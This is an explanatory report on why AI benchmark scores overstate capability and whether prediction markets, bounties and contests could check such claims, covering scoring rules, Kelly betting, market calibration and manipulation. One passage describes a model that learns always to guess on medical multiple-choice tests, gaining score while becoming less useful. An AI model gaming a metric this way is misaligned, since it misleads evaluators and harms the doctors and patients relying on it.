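# Markets, bounties and live contests as checks on AI capability claims

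## Why benchmark scores overstate, and what stakes might add

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Developers publish their models' benchmark scores at each release, and customers, investors and regulators read those scores as evidence of what a model can do. Most benchmarks are curated, meaning that their makers choose the tasks and decide how to grade them. Their scores often fail to predict how a system performs in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI.

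Some researchers have therefore proposed testing models in venues with stakes, such as prediction markets, live trading, bug bounties and prize contests, where someone gains or loses money or standing depending on the outcome. It is an old idea in finance that people take more care over a claim when they stand to lose something if it is wrong. Whether this applies to AI depends on what goes wrong with ordinary scores and on who would bear the losses.

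### From a score to a claim

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and broke each into four linked parts: the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task that stands for that phenomenon, the metric that scores the task, and the claim drawn from the score. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The claim might be that a model "can reason mathematically", which goes well beyond what the metric measures.

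A capability estimate is a claim about how often a given system will succeed at a given kind of work under stated conditions, with an allowance for error. Overclaiming is stating that an AI system can do more, or does it more reliably, than the evidence supports, and it does not require dishonesty. An agent that scores 82% on a benchmark has passed 82% of those tasks under that grader. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that this score can't be read as 82% of the intended capability without separate evidence that the grading rule captures that capability. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) documents the opposite error, in which researchers, disappointed by earlier hype, made false claims about what language models could not do.

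### How a true score becomes a false claim

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data or search results. A contaminated model may recall a solution it could not have worked out. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source software projects, in which a model must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. In an audit reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. Each of the three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's model could give details of a solution, including line numbers, from the task's identifier alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost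 impossible as written. Those tasks account for about six percentage points of its score, though OpenAI does not establish that the model solved all of them from memory.

A developer can also get a flattering number by choosing among honest results. Suppose ten equally good variants of a model each score 60% on average, with a standard deviation of two points from run to run. The best of the ten will score about 63% on average, so reporting only that one adds about three points through luck. Retries can raise a score much more. A system that solves a task 30% of the time will solve it at least once in four independent attempts 76% of the time, since 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76. Readers can interpret both figures correctly if they know how many variants and attempts were used, but they often have little information to judge by. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty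 estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Selection among variants has also inflated scores on public chatbot leaderboards.

Weak graders let bad work through. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro when it gave up on its predecessor, SWE-bench Verified. Frontier models' pass rate on the newer benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Many of the other flaws lower scores instead. Overly strict tests reject correct code, for instance because the programmer chose a different name for a function, so it would be wrong to mark scores down on those tasks.

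Scores can also be inflated through the harness, which is the prompts, tools and surrounding software through which a tester runs a model. A developer who adjusts the harness to suit a benchmark's own tasks raises the model's score on that test with that harness, but customers may see none of the gain. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, attribute the problem to the fact that any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to optimise for. The same can happen in training. They give the example of a model that learns always to guess, which raises its scores on multiple-choice medical questions but makes it worse at supporting a doctor's decisions.

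Finally, a benchmark can overstate capability because its tasks poorly represent the work they are named after. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how much this problem and a weak grader can together inflate scores. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Because maintainers are inconsistent judges, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of those, and METR scaled the models' results accordingly.

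Even after that correction, the maintainers' approval rate was 24 percentage points below the automated score. Without it, the gap would have been 35 points. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the reported problem. METR cautions that each agent had one attempt and no feedback, which is not how human programmers work, and that better prompting might repair many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. Still, the result undermines the inference that a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified can resolve 60% of real software issues.

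### Right once, or right every time

A benchmark score can overstate a model's reliability even when the questions are new and the grader is sound. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The usual headline figure is the share of single answers that are correct. The paper adds a stricter measure, the chance that a model gets all four variants right on four tries each, which takes sixteen correct answers out of sixteen.

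The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. On the strict measure they averaged 85.8%, with the best at 92.4% and the fifth at 80.5%. Occasional errors lower the strict score much more than the single-try score. If a model always answers three variants correctly and gets five of six answers right on the fourth, its single-try accuracy for the family is 96%. But drawing four of those six answers at random gives only a one in three chance that all four are correct. Small differences between models grow in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points when every answer had to be right.

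These figures do not describe everyday use. The researchers kept only questions that had defeated at least one model on a panel of earlier systems, so the exam concentrates on weak spots. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. There is also no human score comparable to the 85.8%. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, less than the top models managed on a single try, but nobody tested whether one person could get through all sixteen without a mistake. Inconsistency explains only part of the models' shortfall, since about half of it came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt. Still, someone who wants to run a model unattended needs to know how often it fails somewhere in a long series, and 97% on a single try is a poor guide to that. Kelly and colleagues exposed this gap by counting results differently on an ordinary benchmark,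 with no money at risk.

### How markets, bounties and contests work

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain bill becomes law this year, and it trades at 60 cents. Someone who thinks the bill has a better than 60% chance can buy the contract, gaining 40 cents if the bill passes and losing 60 if it fails. Whoever takes the other side of the trade has the opposite gain or loss, before fees. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong has a reason to trade against it, which pulls the price towards the traders' combined opinion, so people read 60 cents as a 60% probability. Once the matter is decided, a source named in the rules determines which contracts pay out, a step called settlement. Kalshi and Polymarket are two such exchanges, and researchers have let AI models trade on both.

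A bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who finds a flaw. A software company, for example, publishes a list of the systems that outsiders may probe and the price it will pay for each kind of flaw. It checks the reports it receives and pays for the ones it accepts. Participants don't put down a deposit, so someone who finds nothing loses only time and perhaps computing costs.

In a prize contest, every entrant gets the same problem and deadline, and the organisers rank the entries by a published rule or a panel of judges. Only the top places win prizes, so a good entry can earn nothing, and an entrant who is behind may do best to try a risky approach. A winning result is therefore an uncertain guide to what the winner would normally achieve.

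### The case for stakes

A 2024 proposal was to test a language model by letting it trade on Polymarket with web search, a place to keep notes and the ability to run code. Polymarket's contracts cover elections, sport, science and economic data, so a profitable trader would need broad knowledge and sound judgement about probabilities. Profit has no upper limit, so the test should not saturate the way a benchmark does when the best models approach full marks. It also has a natural zero, roughly the performance of the average trader. The proposal held that nobody could game the test, because the events have not happened and so the answers cannot be in the training data, and because any trick that improved a model's results would itself make real money. *Prediction Arena* (2026), a benchmark that put a version of this into practice with real capital, rests on the same idea that live markets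 provide a ground truth that "cannot be gamed or overfitted".

Much of this is right. No developer can train on next month's election result, and a model cannot persuade an exchange to pay out on a losing contract. The argument also addresses a real worry about incentives, since *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that firms have more reason to shape benchmarks as more depends on the scores. But "cannot be gamed" goes too far. Using future events protects the answers but does not prevent selective reporting. A developer could open ten accounts, run ten versions of a model and announce only the best result. It could also choose which month to report. A further weakness, acknowledged in the 2024 proposal, is that the difficulty of beating a market changes with the other traders and the news, so 5% returns in March and June need not reflect the same skill.

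### Four features under one word

"Stakes" loosely covers several properties that a venue can have separately. Venues differ in whether the answer exists yet, whether opponents gain from a model's errors, whether an outside party settles the result, and whether anyone loses something because of an error.

| Venue | Does the answer exist yet? | Do opponents gain from errors? | Who settles the result? | Who pays for an error? |
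|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Yes, often online | No | The makers' grader, often run by the developer | Nobody directly |
| Outside test on hidden questions | Yes, but out of reach | No | The outside tester | Nobody directly |
| Prediction market | No | Yes | A source named in the rules | Whoever funded the account |
| Bug bounty | The flaw exists, but may be unknown | Only if a rival reports it first | Usually the sponsor | The searcher, in time and computing |
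| Prize contest | Often known to the organisers alone | Yes, through the ranking | Organisers or judges | The entrant, in effort |

The best protection against contamination is to ask questions whose answers do not exist yet. The alternative is to ask a model about past events while hiding what happened, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example of how that fails. A search for "January 6th" limited to pages from 2020 still returns results with an oddly strong link to American politics, which hints at the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Live questions remove such hints, but a model can still copy human forecasts, and in a market it can see the best available one as the current price.

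Opponents who profit from a model's mistakes keep a test hard because they look for bad habits that a fixed list of questions could miss. But the result is then relative to those opponents, so a trading record shows how a model did against whoever happened to be on the other side of its trades.

Having outsiders settle the results addresses the problem of graders that a developer has chosen or learned to satisfy, and it requires no betting. The United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has set up a programme in which developers can volunteer their models for tests on unseen data inside a closed environment, which NIST presents as a safeguard against contamination. Humanity's First Exam keeps 432 of its 544 questions private. An earlier benchmark of expert-level questions, Humanity's Last Exam, has a hidden test set and also offered prize money. The Brighter Side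 of News' *Humanity's last exam, the test that modern AI still struggles to pass* reports a pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the top questions. The prizes rewarded people for writing good questions, so they gave developers no reason to describe a model's score accurately.

A benchmark with fresh or private questions and an independent grader already has a good part of what people hope to get from a market, but it lacks an adversary trying to prove the claim wrong and a loss for whoever turns out to be wrong.

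### Who loses when the model is wrong

If a sponsor gives a model $10,000 to trade with and the model loses it all, the sponsor bears the loss. A human trader who loses $10,000 of their own money becomes more careful or leaves the market. The model has no money of its own to lose, so the loss is only a low score, and the model will trade the same way tomorrow unless somebody uses the result to retrain it.

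Market prices are hard to beat because the traders who set them risk their own savings, and so have reason to find out what they can before they buy or sell. A model can be tested against those prices without betting. A tester could record the model's probability and the market price at the same moment, wait for the event and see which was closer. Real bets add a narrower check, since the model must also find someone willing to trade the quantity it wants at the quoted price, and pay the fees.

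Developers already have a lot at stake in benchmark scores, through sales and investment, but they gain from a high score whether or not it is accurate. Entering a model in a trading contest does little to change that. A win brings publicity, and the money at risk is trivial to a large company, which may never need to mention a loss.

An outside trader who buys a contract on whether a model will top a ranking has more reason to be honest, since the trader profits by being right about the model and, barring other interests, gains nothing by flattering it. A developer can give itself a similar incentive by offering a bounty for failures in its own system. It then has to pay for each valid report, so it loses money if it overestimates how sound the system is. The weakness is that the company that would have to pay usually also decides which reports are valid.

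## What a betting profit measures

A model that trades on a prediction market has to estimate how likely an event is and then decide how much to bet. Statisticians have had good ways of scoring such estimates since 1950. A trader's profit equals one of these scores under one staking strategy, but under others a trader with a worse score can earn more.

### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. Scoring forecasters by the gap between the two, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, encourages exaggeration. Under this rule, a forecaster who gives 70% to something that happens has an error of 0.30. Someone who believes in a 70% chance and says so expects an average error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but can reduce it to 0.30 by claiming to be 100% sure.

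A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. The meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Brier's solution was to square the gap. The Brier score on one question is (r − y)², where r is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes the chance is p expects a score of

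p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is the same whatever the forecaster states, and the squared term is zero only when r = p. Forecasters therefore get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating what they believe. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 100% gives 0.30.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Giving 70% to an event that occurs costs 0.36, giving it 1% costs 4.6, and giving it zero costs an infinite amount. The expected penalty is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope is zero only at r = p, which is its minimum, so honesty wins here too. Any other answer raises the expected penalty by

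D(p‖r) = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a forecast r is from the true probability p. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise.

Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scoring rules can still disagree about which of two mistaken forecasters is better. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 20%. The Brier score slightly favours 1%, which is off by nine percentage points rather than ten. The logarithmic score strongly favours 20%, because it penalises 1% heavily in the one case in ten where the event happens. This difference matters for betting.

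### Hanson's market maker, and what Kalshi and Polymarket use instead

In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson turned the logarithmic score into a market. A sponsor posts an opening probability, and anyone may change it. Each trader who does receives b times the logarithm of their new probability for the actual outcome, minus b times the logarithm of the old one, where b is a constant the sponsor chooses.

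With b = $100, a trader who moves the probability from 60% to 65% gains 100 × ln(0.65/0.60), or $8.00, if the event happens and loses $13.35 if it doesn't. A trader who believes the probability is 65% expects to make about 53 cents from this move, and would expect less from stopping at any other figure. Each trader in effect pays off the previous one, so the payments in the middle cancel and the sponsor owes only the difference between the opening and closing scores. In a yes-or-no market that opens at 50%, the sponsor owes at most b ln 2, or about $69, however many people trade.

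Software usually presents the same rule as a seller that always has contracts available, so nobody has to wait for a trader with the opposite view. Once it has sold x contracts on Yes and z on No, the price of Yes is e^(x/b) / (e^(x/b) + e^(z/b)), which rises with every Yes contract sold. Choosing b is difficult. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) notes that if b is too small, tiny trades cause large price moves, and if it is too large, prices barely move and the operator underwrites a large subsidy.

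The big exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi match orders between traders, although it is commonly believed that they use Hanson's rule. Murtazin's programming tutorial, *Polymarket Edge*, wrongly says that Polymarket has no traditional order book and runs on that rule. Kalshi's *Who are you trading with?* says that customers always trade against another member and never against the exchange. Polymarket's *Prices & Orderbook* explains that someone offering 60 cents for Yes is matched with someone offering 40 cents for No, and their combined dollar becomes one contract of each kind. Polymarket once used an automated market maker with a different formula from Hanson's, but it switched to an order book around 2022, according to *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026). Smaller venues still use Hanson's rule, including Delphi, which Gensyn describes in its *Delphi LMSR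 Technical Report* (2025).

What a profit means depends on the market's mechanism. Under Hanson's rule, the sponsor pays for information, so traders as a group can profit by making the price more accurate. On an order book, a model's profit comes from other traders. An order book also has a spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest a seller accepts. In Polymarket's example, those prices are 34 and 40 cents. The site displays the midpoint, 37, but anyone who wants to buy at once pays 40.

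### How much to stake

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), J. L. Kelly of Bell Labs asked how much a gambler with good but imperfect tips should bet. Staking everything on each bet gives the highest average wealth, because a very few gamblers become immensely rich, but anyone who keeps doing it will eventually go broke. Kelly proposed maximising the long-run growth rate of the gambler's wealth instead of its average.

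Suppose a contract costs q and pays $1, and a trader who believes the probability is p, higher than q, spends a fraction f of their wealth on it. If the event happens, their wealth changes by a factor of 1 − f + f/q. If it doesn't, the factor is 1 − f. Over many bets these factors multiply, so their logarithms add up, and the trader should maximise the expected logarithm:

p ln(1 − f + f/q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

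Setting the slope to zero gives the Kelly stake, f = (p − q)/(1 − q). The two factors then simplify to p/q if the event happens and (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the price is too high buys No, using the same rule with 1 − p and 1 − q in place of p and q, and gets the same two factors.

The trader chose the stake using p, but the event happens with its true probability, p*. The expected growth in log wealth per bet is therefore

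p* ln(p/q) + (1 − p*) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) = D(p*‖q) − D(p*‖p)

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) bases a benchmark on this identity, in which AI models bet through a replayed football season. All of the models lost money on average. D(p*‖q) is the market's distance from the truth, and D(p*‖p) is the forecaster's. Profit measures accuracy relative to the market, because a Kelly bettor's wealth grows in the long run if the forecaster is closer to the truth than the market, and shrinks if the market is closer.

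The change in log wealth on each bet equals the market's logarithmic penalty minus the forecaster's, and the profit measures nothing beyond that difference. Anyone who recorded both probabilities could calculate the same figure without placing a bet.

"Accuracy" here means accuracy by the logarithmic score. If the event with a 10% chance trades at 20 cents, the forecaster who says 1% has a better expected Brier score than the market. But if they bet by the Kelly rule, they stake 95% of their wealth on No and lose, on average, about 0.108 in log wealth per bet. Kelly's argument also depends on reinvesting the winnings. Kelly noted that a gambler who may bet only one dollar a week, and may not reinvest, should maximise expected profit instead.

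### A worked example

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the market price is 60 cents. The table shows what happens to traders with different beliefs who each have $1,000, follow the Kelly rule and pay no costs.

| Trader's belief | Stake on Yes | Wealth if it happens | Wealth if it doesn't | Expected log growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 65% | $125 | $1,083 | $875 | +0.016 |
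| 70% | $250 | $1,167 | $750 | +0.022 |
| 80% | $500 | $1,333 | $500 | −0.007 |
| 85% | $625 | $1,417 | $375 | −0.050 |

The 65% forecaster is five points from the truth and the market is ten points away, so this forecaster gains about 1.6% per bet and has a median outcome of about $4,900 after 100 such bets. The 85% forecaster is right that the price is too low but is further from the truth than the market, and has a median outcome of less than $7 after 100 bets. The 80% forecaster is as far from the truth as the market, in the other direction, and roughly breaks even. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) derives a simple version of this pattern for bets near even odds, where growth is proportional to the square of the true advantage minus the square of the forecaster's error.

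If the price is already 70 cents, a forecaster who also says 70% has no reason to bet, and anyone who says something else loses money on average. A smaller improvement in the market price would also turn the 65% forecaster's profit into a loss. At 68 cents, that forecaster would bet on No and lose about 0.005 per bet, with the same beliefs and Brier score as before.

Trading costs also reduce the gain. If the midpoint is 60 cents but the forecaster has to pay 62 to buy, the 65% forecaster's growth falls from 0.016 to about 0.008. The four-cent spread removes nearly half the gain, even though the forecaster reduces the stake to 7.9% of their wealth. A trader who believed 61% would not buy at all, since the asking price is above their estimate, so their view might never appear in a trading record even if it were better than the market's.

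### How many bets it takes

A single bet either raises the 65% forecaster's log wealth by 0.080 or lowers it by 0.134. The standard deviation of this change is (0.080 + 0.134) × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.098, which is six times the expected gain. After 20 such independent bets, the 65% forecaster has a 23% chance of being behind, while the 85% forecaster, who will lose nearly everything if the betting continues, has a 42% chance of being ahead.

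The standard error of the average gain shrinks with the square root of the number of bets. After about 145 independent bets, the expected gain of 0.016 is 1.96 standard errors above zero, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A forecaster with this edge still has only about an even chance of crossing the threshold, because the actual result will fall below the expected one about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 300 bets.

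The forecaster who knows the true probability, 70%, needs more bets to prove it than the forecaster who estimates 65%. Under the Kelly rule, the 70% forecaster stakes twice as much, which raises growth by about a third but more than doubles the standard deviation. This forecaster therefore needs about 690 bets for an 80% chance of detection.

These numbers all assume that the market price is off by ten points, which is a very large error to find hundreds of times. If the true probability is 62% and the price is 60 cents, even a forecaster who knows that probability needs about 18,600 bets for the same 80% chance. The error is a fifth as large, but the forecaster needs about 27 times as many bets.

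The calculation also assumes that the bets are independent, and real ones often aren't. A model might make ten bets on different thresholds for the same inflation figure, and one surprise in that figure could make most of them lose. Suppose 300 bets come in 30 groups of ten, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as it would be if the bets were independent, so the 300 bets carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. Running a model several times over the same events creates a similar problem. Grady and colleagues warn that their tests may overstate significance because every run used the same schedule of matches.

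### Reading a loss, a break-even and a gain

The link between profit and accuracy holds only for traders who stake by the Kelly rule at the prices in the formula. Suppose the 85% forecaster instead bets a flat $10 each time. Each bet buys 16.7 contracts, worth 70 cents each on average, for an expected profit of $1.67. The forecaster now makes money steadily with the same beliefs that led to ruin before, although they are still less accurate than the market's. A flat bet makes money on average whenever the true probability of winning is higher than the price paid per $1 contract.

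Hubáček and Šír (2020), in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, prove a more general version of this. A trader can make systematic profits with a model that predicts worse than the market if its errors are sufficiently unrelated to the market's. The paper recommends training models so that their errors are less correlated with the market's, instead of making their predictions as accurate as possible.

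Execution can also make profit a poor measure of accuracy. An agent has to place the order it intended, at a price it can get, before the price moves. One model in KellyBench wrote a correct function for Kelly stakes but never used it when placing bets. Such a failure matters when assessing whether an agent can handle money, but it isn't evidence of how well the model judges probabilities.

A convincing loss over many independent bets shows that the whole system, meaning the model, its staking and its execution, could not beat the market's prices after costs. It does not show that the model forecasts badly, since good forecasts can also lose money when the market's are better or the stakes are too large. Breaking even is harder to interpret. The model may match the market's accuracy, have a small edge that costs use up, or have copied the market price and hardly traded, which takes no forecasting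 skill.

A convincing gain is stronger evidence. If the model sized its bets by the Kelly rule, the gain shows that its probabilities were closer to the truth, by the logarithmic score, than the prices it paid. If it sized them any other way, the gain shows only that it found profitable bets. Either way, the gain is weaker evidence in a market with few traders, which is much easier to beat than a busy one.

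A final account balance combines the model's forecasting, its staking and the cost of execution with luck. A tester can separate most of these. To isolate the forecasting, the tester can score the model's probabilities against the market prices, as in a test without bets, provided that the record includes the decisions not to trade. Comparing the actual profit with the profit from Kelly stakes shows how much the model's own staking gained or lost. The difference between the quoted prices and the prices at which the model traded is the cost of execution.

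## How accurate market prices are, and how they are manipulated

Beating a market is impressive only if its prices are accurate. Prices on the large exchanges are a good guide overall, but there is a persistent error at very high and very low prices. Prices in small markets can be very cheap to manipulate. Manipulation does the most damage when a trader can influence the event or the number that settles the contract.

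### How often prices come true

Much of the early evidence comes from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange at the University of Iowa. Its first market took bets on the candidates' vote shares in the 1988 US presidential election, and its prices predicted those shares better than opinion polls did. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reports in its literature review that Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008) found that the Iowa markets continued to predict well, and that Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) found similar accuracy in several lesser-known markets. The Iowa exchange capped how much each person could bet, so its accuracy did not depend on large stakes.

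Bürgi and colleagues studied Kalshi, which has no such cap. They checked how often contracts at each price paid out, using 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events from 2021 to April 2025. If prices are well calibrated, contracts at 60 cents pay out 60% of the time, and Kalshi's prices came fairly close to this. The average error shrank each day as a market neared its close and fell steeply on the last day. A model that trades a few hours before the close therefore faces much more accurate prices than one that trades ten days earlier.

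Prices are inaccurate at the extremes. Buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Economists call this tendency to overpay for unlikely outcomes the favourite–longshot bias, and it is one of the oldest findings about betting. An error of a cent or two is a large share of a low price. If a 5-cent contract pays out 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% of their stake on average, while those who take the other side at 95 cents gain only 2%. The bias affects a large part of the exchange, since about two-thirds of the prices in the sample were either 10 cents or less or 90 cents or more.

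Returns on Kalshi also depend on whether a trader posts offers (a maker) or accepts them (a taker). Takers lost 31% on the average contract and makers lost about 10%, counting every contract equally however much money was in it. Kalshi charged only takers a fee at the time, but the fee was never much more than 7% of the price, so it explains only part of the gap. An AI agent that always accepts the best available offer starts at a disadvantage unrelated to its forecasts. Posting offers is also risky, because nobody may accept them, or someone may accept one only because fresh news has made it a bad offer for the agent.

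In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) analyzes 41.6 million Kalshi trades and traces much of the market makers' income to people betting too much on Yes in markets that mostly settled No.

### The same trades, counted three ways

Polymarket also shows a long-shot bias, but its size and even its direction depend on how the data are averaged. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used records of 588 million trades between November 2022 and March 2026. Polymarket groups related contracts into events, such as the 2024 presidential election, which had a separate contract for each candidate.

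| What counts equally | Return on purchases below 10 cents | Return on purchases at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | +0.3% |
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | +0.8% |
| Each event | +4.1% | Positive |

Long shots did worst in events with many contracts and in events where the most money was bet on long shots. Counting each event once gives both kinds of event less weight, so the average return changes sign. The 19.3% loss is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval includes zero. Cryptocurrency and politics show the bias whether each contract or each dollar is weighted equally, but in sport the long shots made money under both weightings. A benchmark that reports a model's average return per contract could therefore give a different result from one that reports it per event, even with the same trades.

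Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that traders at every level of experience lost money on long shots, even when they posted their own offers. Bürgi and colleagues show that modest disagreement among traders, plus a slight tendency to overestimate small probabilities, is enough to reproduce the pattern on Kalshi. They also found some evidence that the pattern weakened in 2025.

A model can exploit these errors without knowing anything about the events. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that political prices on both exchanges tend to be too close to 50%. This suggests that a program would beat the market's forecasts on average just by moving every political price slightly further from 50%. A tester can allow for this by comparing the model with both the raw prices and prices corrected for the known bias.

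A trader can also achieve a high success rate by buying only favourites. If contracts at 95 cents are correctly priced, a trader who buys 20 unrelated ones has a 36% chance of winning all 20 (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), even though the expected profit is zero.

### More money, and not always better prices

There is only weak evidence that prices are more accurate where more money changes hands, as they should be if stakes make people careful. Bürgi and colleagues sorted Kalshi's contracts into fifths by trading volume and found the long-shot bias in all of them. Their estimates imply that a 5-cent contract was worth about 2.8 cents in the least-traded fifth and 3.5 cents in the most-traded, so the error was about a third smaller in the most-traded fifth.

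The head of a company that sells AI forecasts, and so competes with prediction markets, surveyed Kalshi and Polymarket contracts in Asterisk (2026). Higher volume was associated with better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. Shorter markets showed no statistically significant link. The survey suggests that the busiest short markets may attract people who bet for fun, and that a large volume may come from a few people betting thousands of dollars each.

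Clinton and Huang, in *Prediction Markets?*, analysed more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the 2024 US election campaign. Their main result, as quoted in Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets*, was that 93% of the markets on PredictIt, an exchange with capped stakes, predicted the outcome better than chance, against 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. These percentages would be a fair ranking of the exchanges only if their questions were equally hard. Many of the outcomes also depended on the same national vote, so the 2,500 markets amount to far fewer independent tests. Clinton and Huang also found different prices for identical contracts on different exchanges, and at most one of those prices can be right. The same forecast from a model could therefore appear to have an edge over the market on one exchange and none on another.

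Most markets are also small. Asterisk reports that sport makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's. From about 194,000 markets, the survey picked out 6,797 whose forecasts might be useful to people other than bettors. Among those that track risks such as wars and bank failures, the median market had a lifetime trading volume of $82,000. Among those that help interpret economic news, such as markets on recession or inflation, the median had fallen to $13,000 by the end of 2025.

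Kalshi's weekly markets on Covid-19 cases and vaccinations averaged only $8,000. One of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of 2021, a week before the Omicron variant arrived. Cases did exceed 35,000. One miss is weak evidence that the markets were inaccurate, since 3% events do happen, but Asterisk counts it among several big misses in that series.

To show that a model has broad knowledge, a developer has to test it on many subjects. Outside sport, cryptocurrency and elections, that means using many thinly traded markets, where prices are easier to move.

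### Moving the price

The simplest form of manipulation is buying a contract to raise its price. A candidate's supporters might do this to make the campaign look strong, and accept the trading loss as an advertising cost.

For years, researchers mostly concluded that price manipulation does little harm. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) summarises the main results. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) ran laboratory markets with manipulators among the traders. The other traders expected biased orders and discounted them, and prices stayed just as accurate. Historical studies of real manipulation attempts found that prices soon moved back.

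Neither laboratory markets nor real attempts at manipulation settle the matter. Laboratory markets usually consist of students betting on abstract questions, such as the number of balls in an urn. Real attempts are hard to interpret because nobody can observe what the price would have been without them. Rothschild and Sethi examined one such case, a large trader on the exchange Intrade whose bets during the 2012 presidential election looked like manipulation.

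Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment on Manifold, a site where people bet with a currency they could buy with dollars and donate to charity but not cash out. In each of 817 markets, the researchers randomly chose whether to bet on Yes until the price rose by five percentage points, bet on No until it fell by five, or do nothing. They excluded markets that would have cost more than about $2 to move.

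The average price gap between markets manipulated upward and those manipulated downward was ten points at first, 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Other traders had undone less than half of the distortion in two months.

Markets with more traders recovered faster. Those with more traders than the median lost 33% of the distortion within a week, and the rest lost 17%. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site without betting, lost 47%, compared with 23% for other markets, though that difference is only weakly significant. Rasooly and Rozzi had predicted both patterns from a model in which traders partly base their beliefs on the price. In the extreme case, where every trader adopts the current price as their estimate, the distortion never fades. AI forecasters that copy the market price would have the same effect.

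These pushes were small, as were the markets, which averaged 27 traders each. Moving a presidential market holding hundreds of millions of dollars would cost far more. Play money doesn't seem to explain the result. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, with four-point pushes that cost $16 on average. Prices again moved part of the way back, but throughout the six or seven days of data, the markets pushed up had a higher average price than those pushed down.

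### When manipulators pay for better prices

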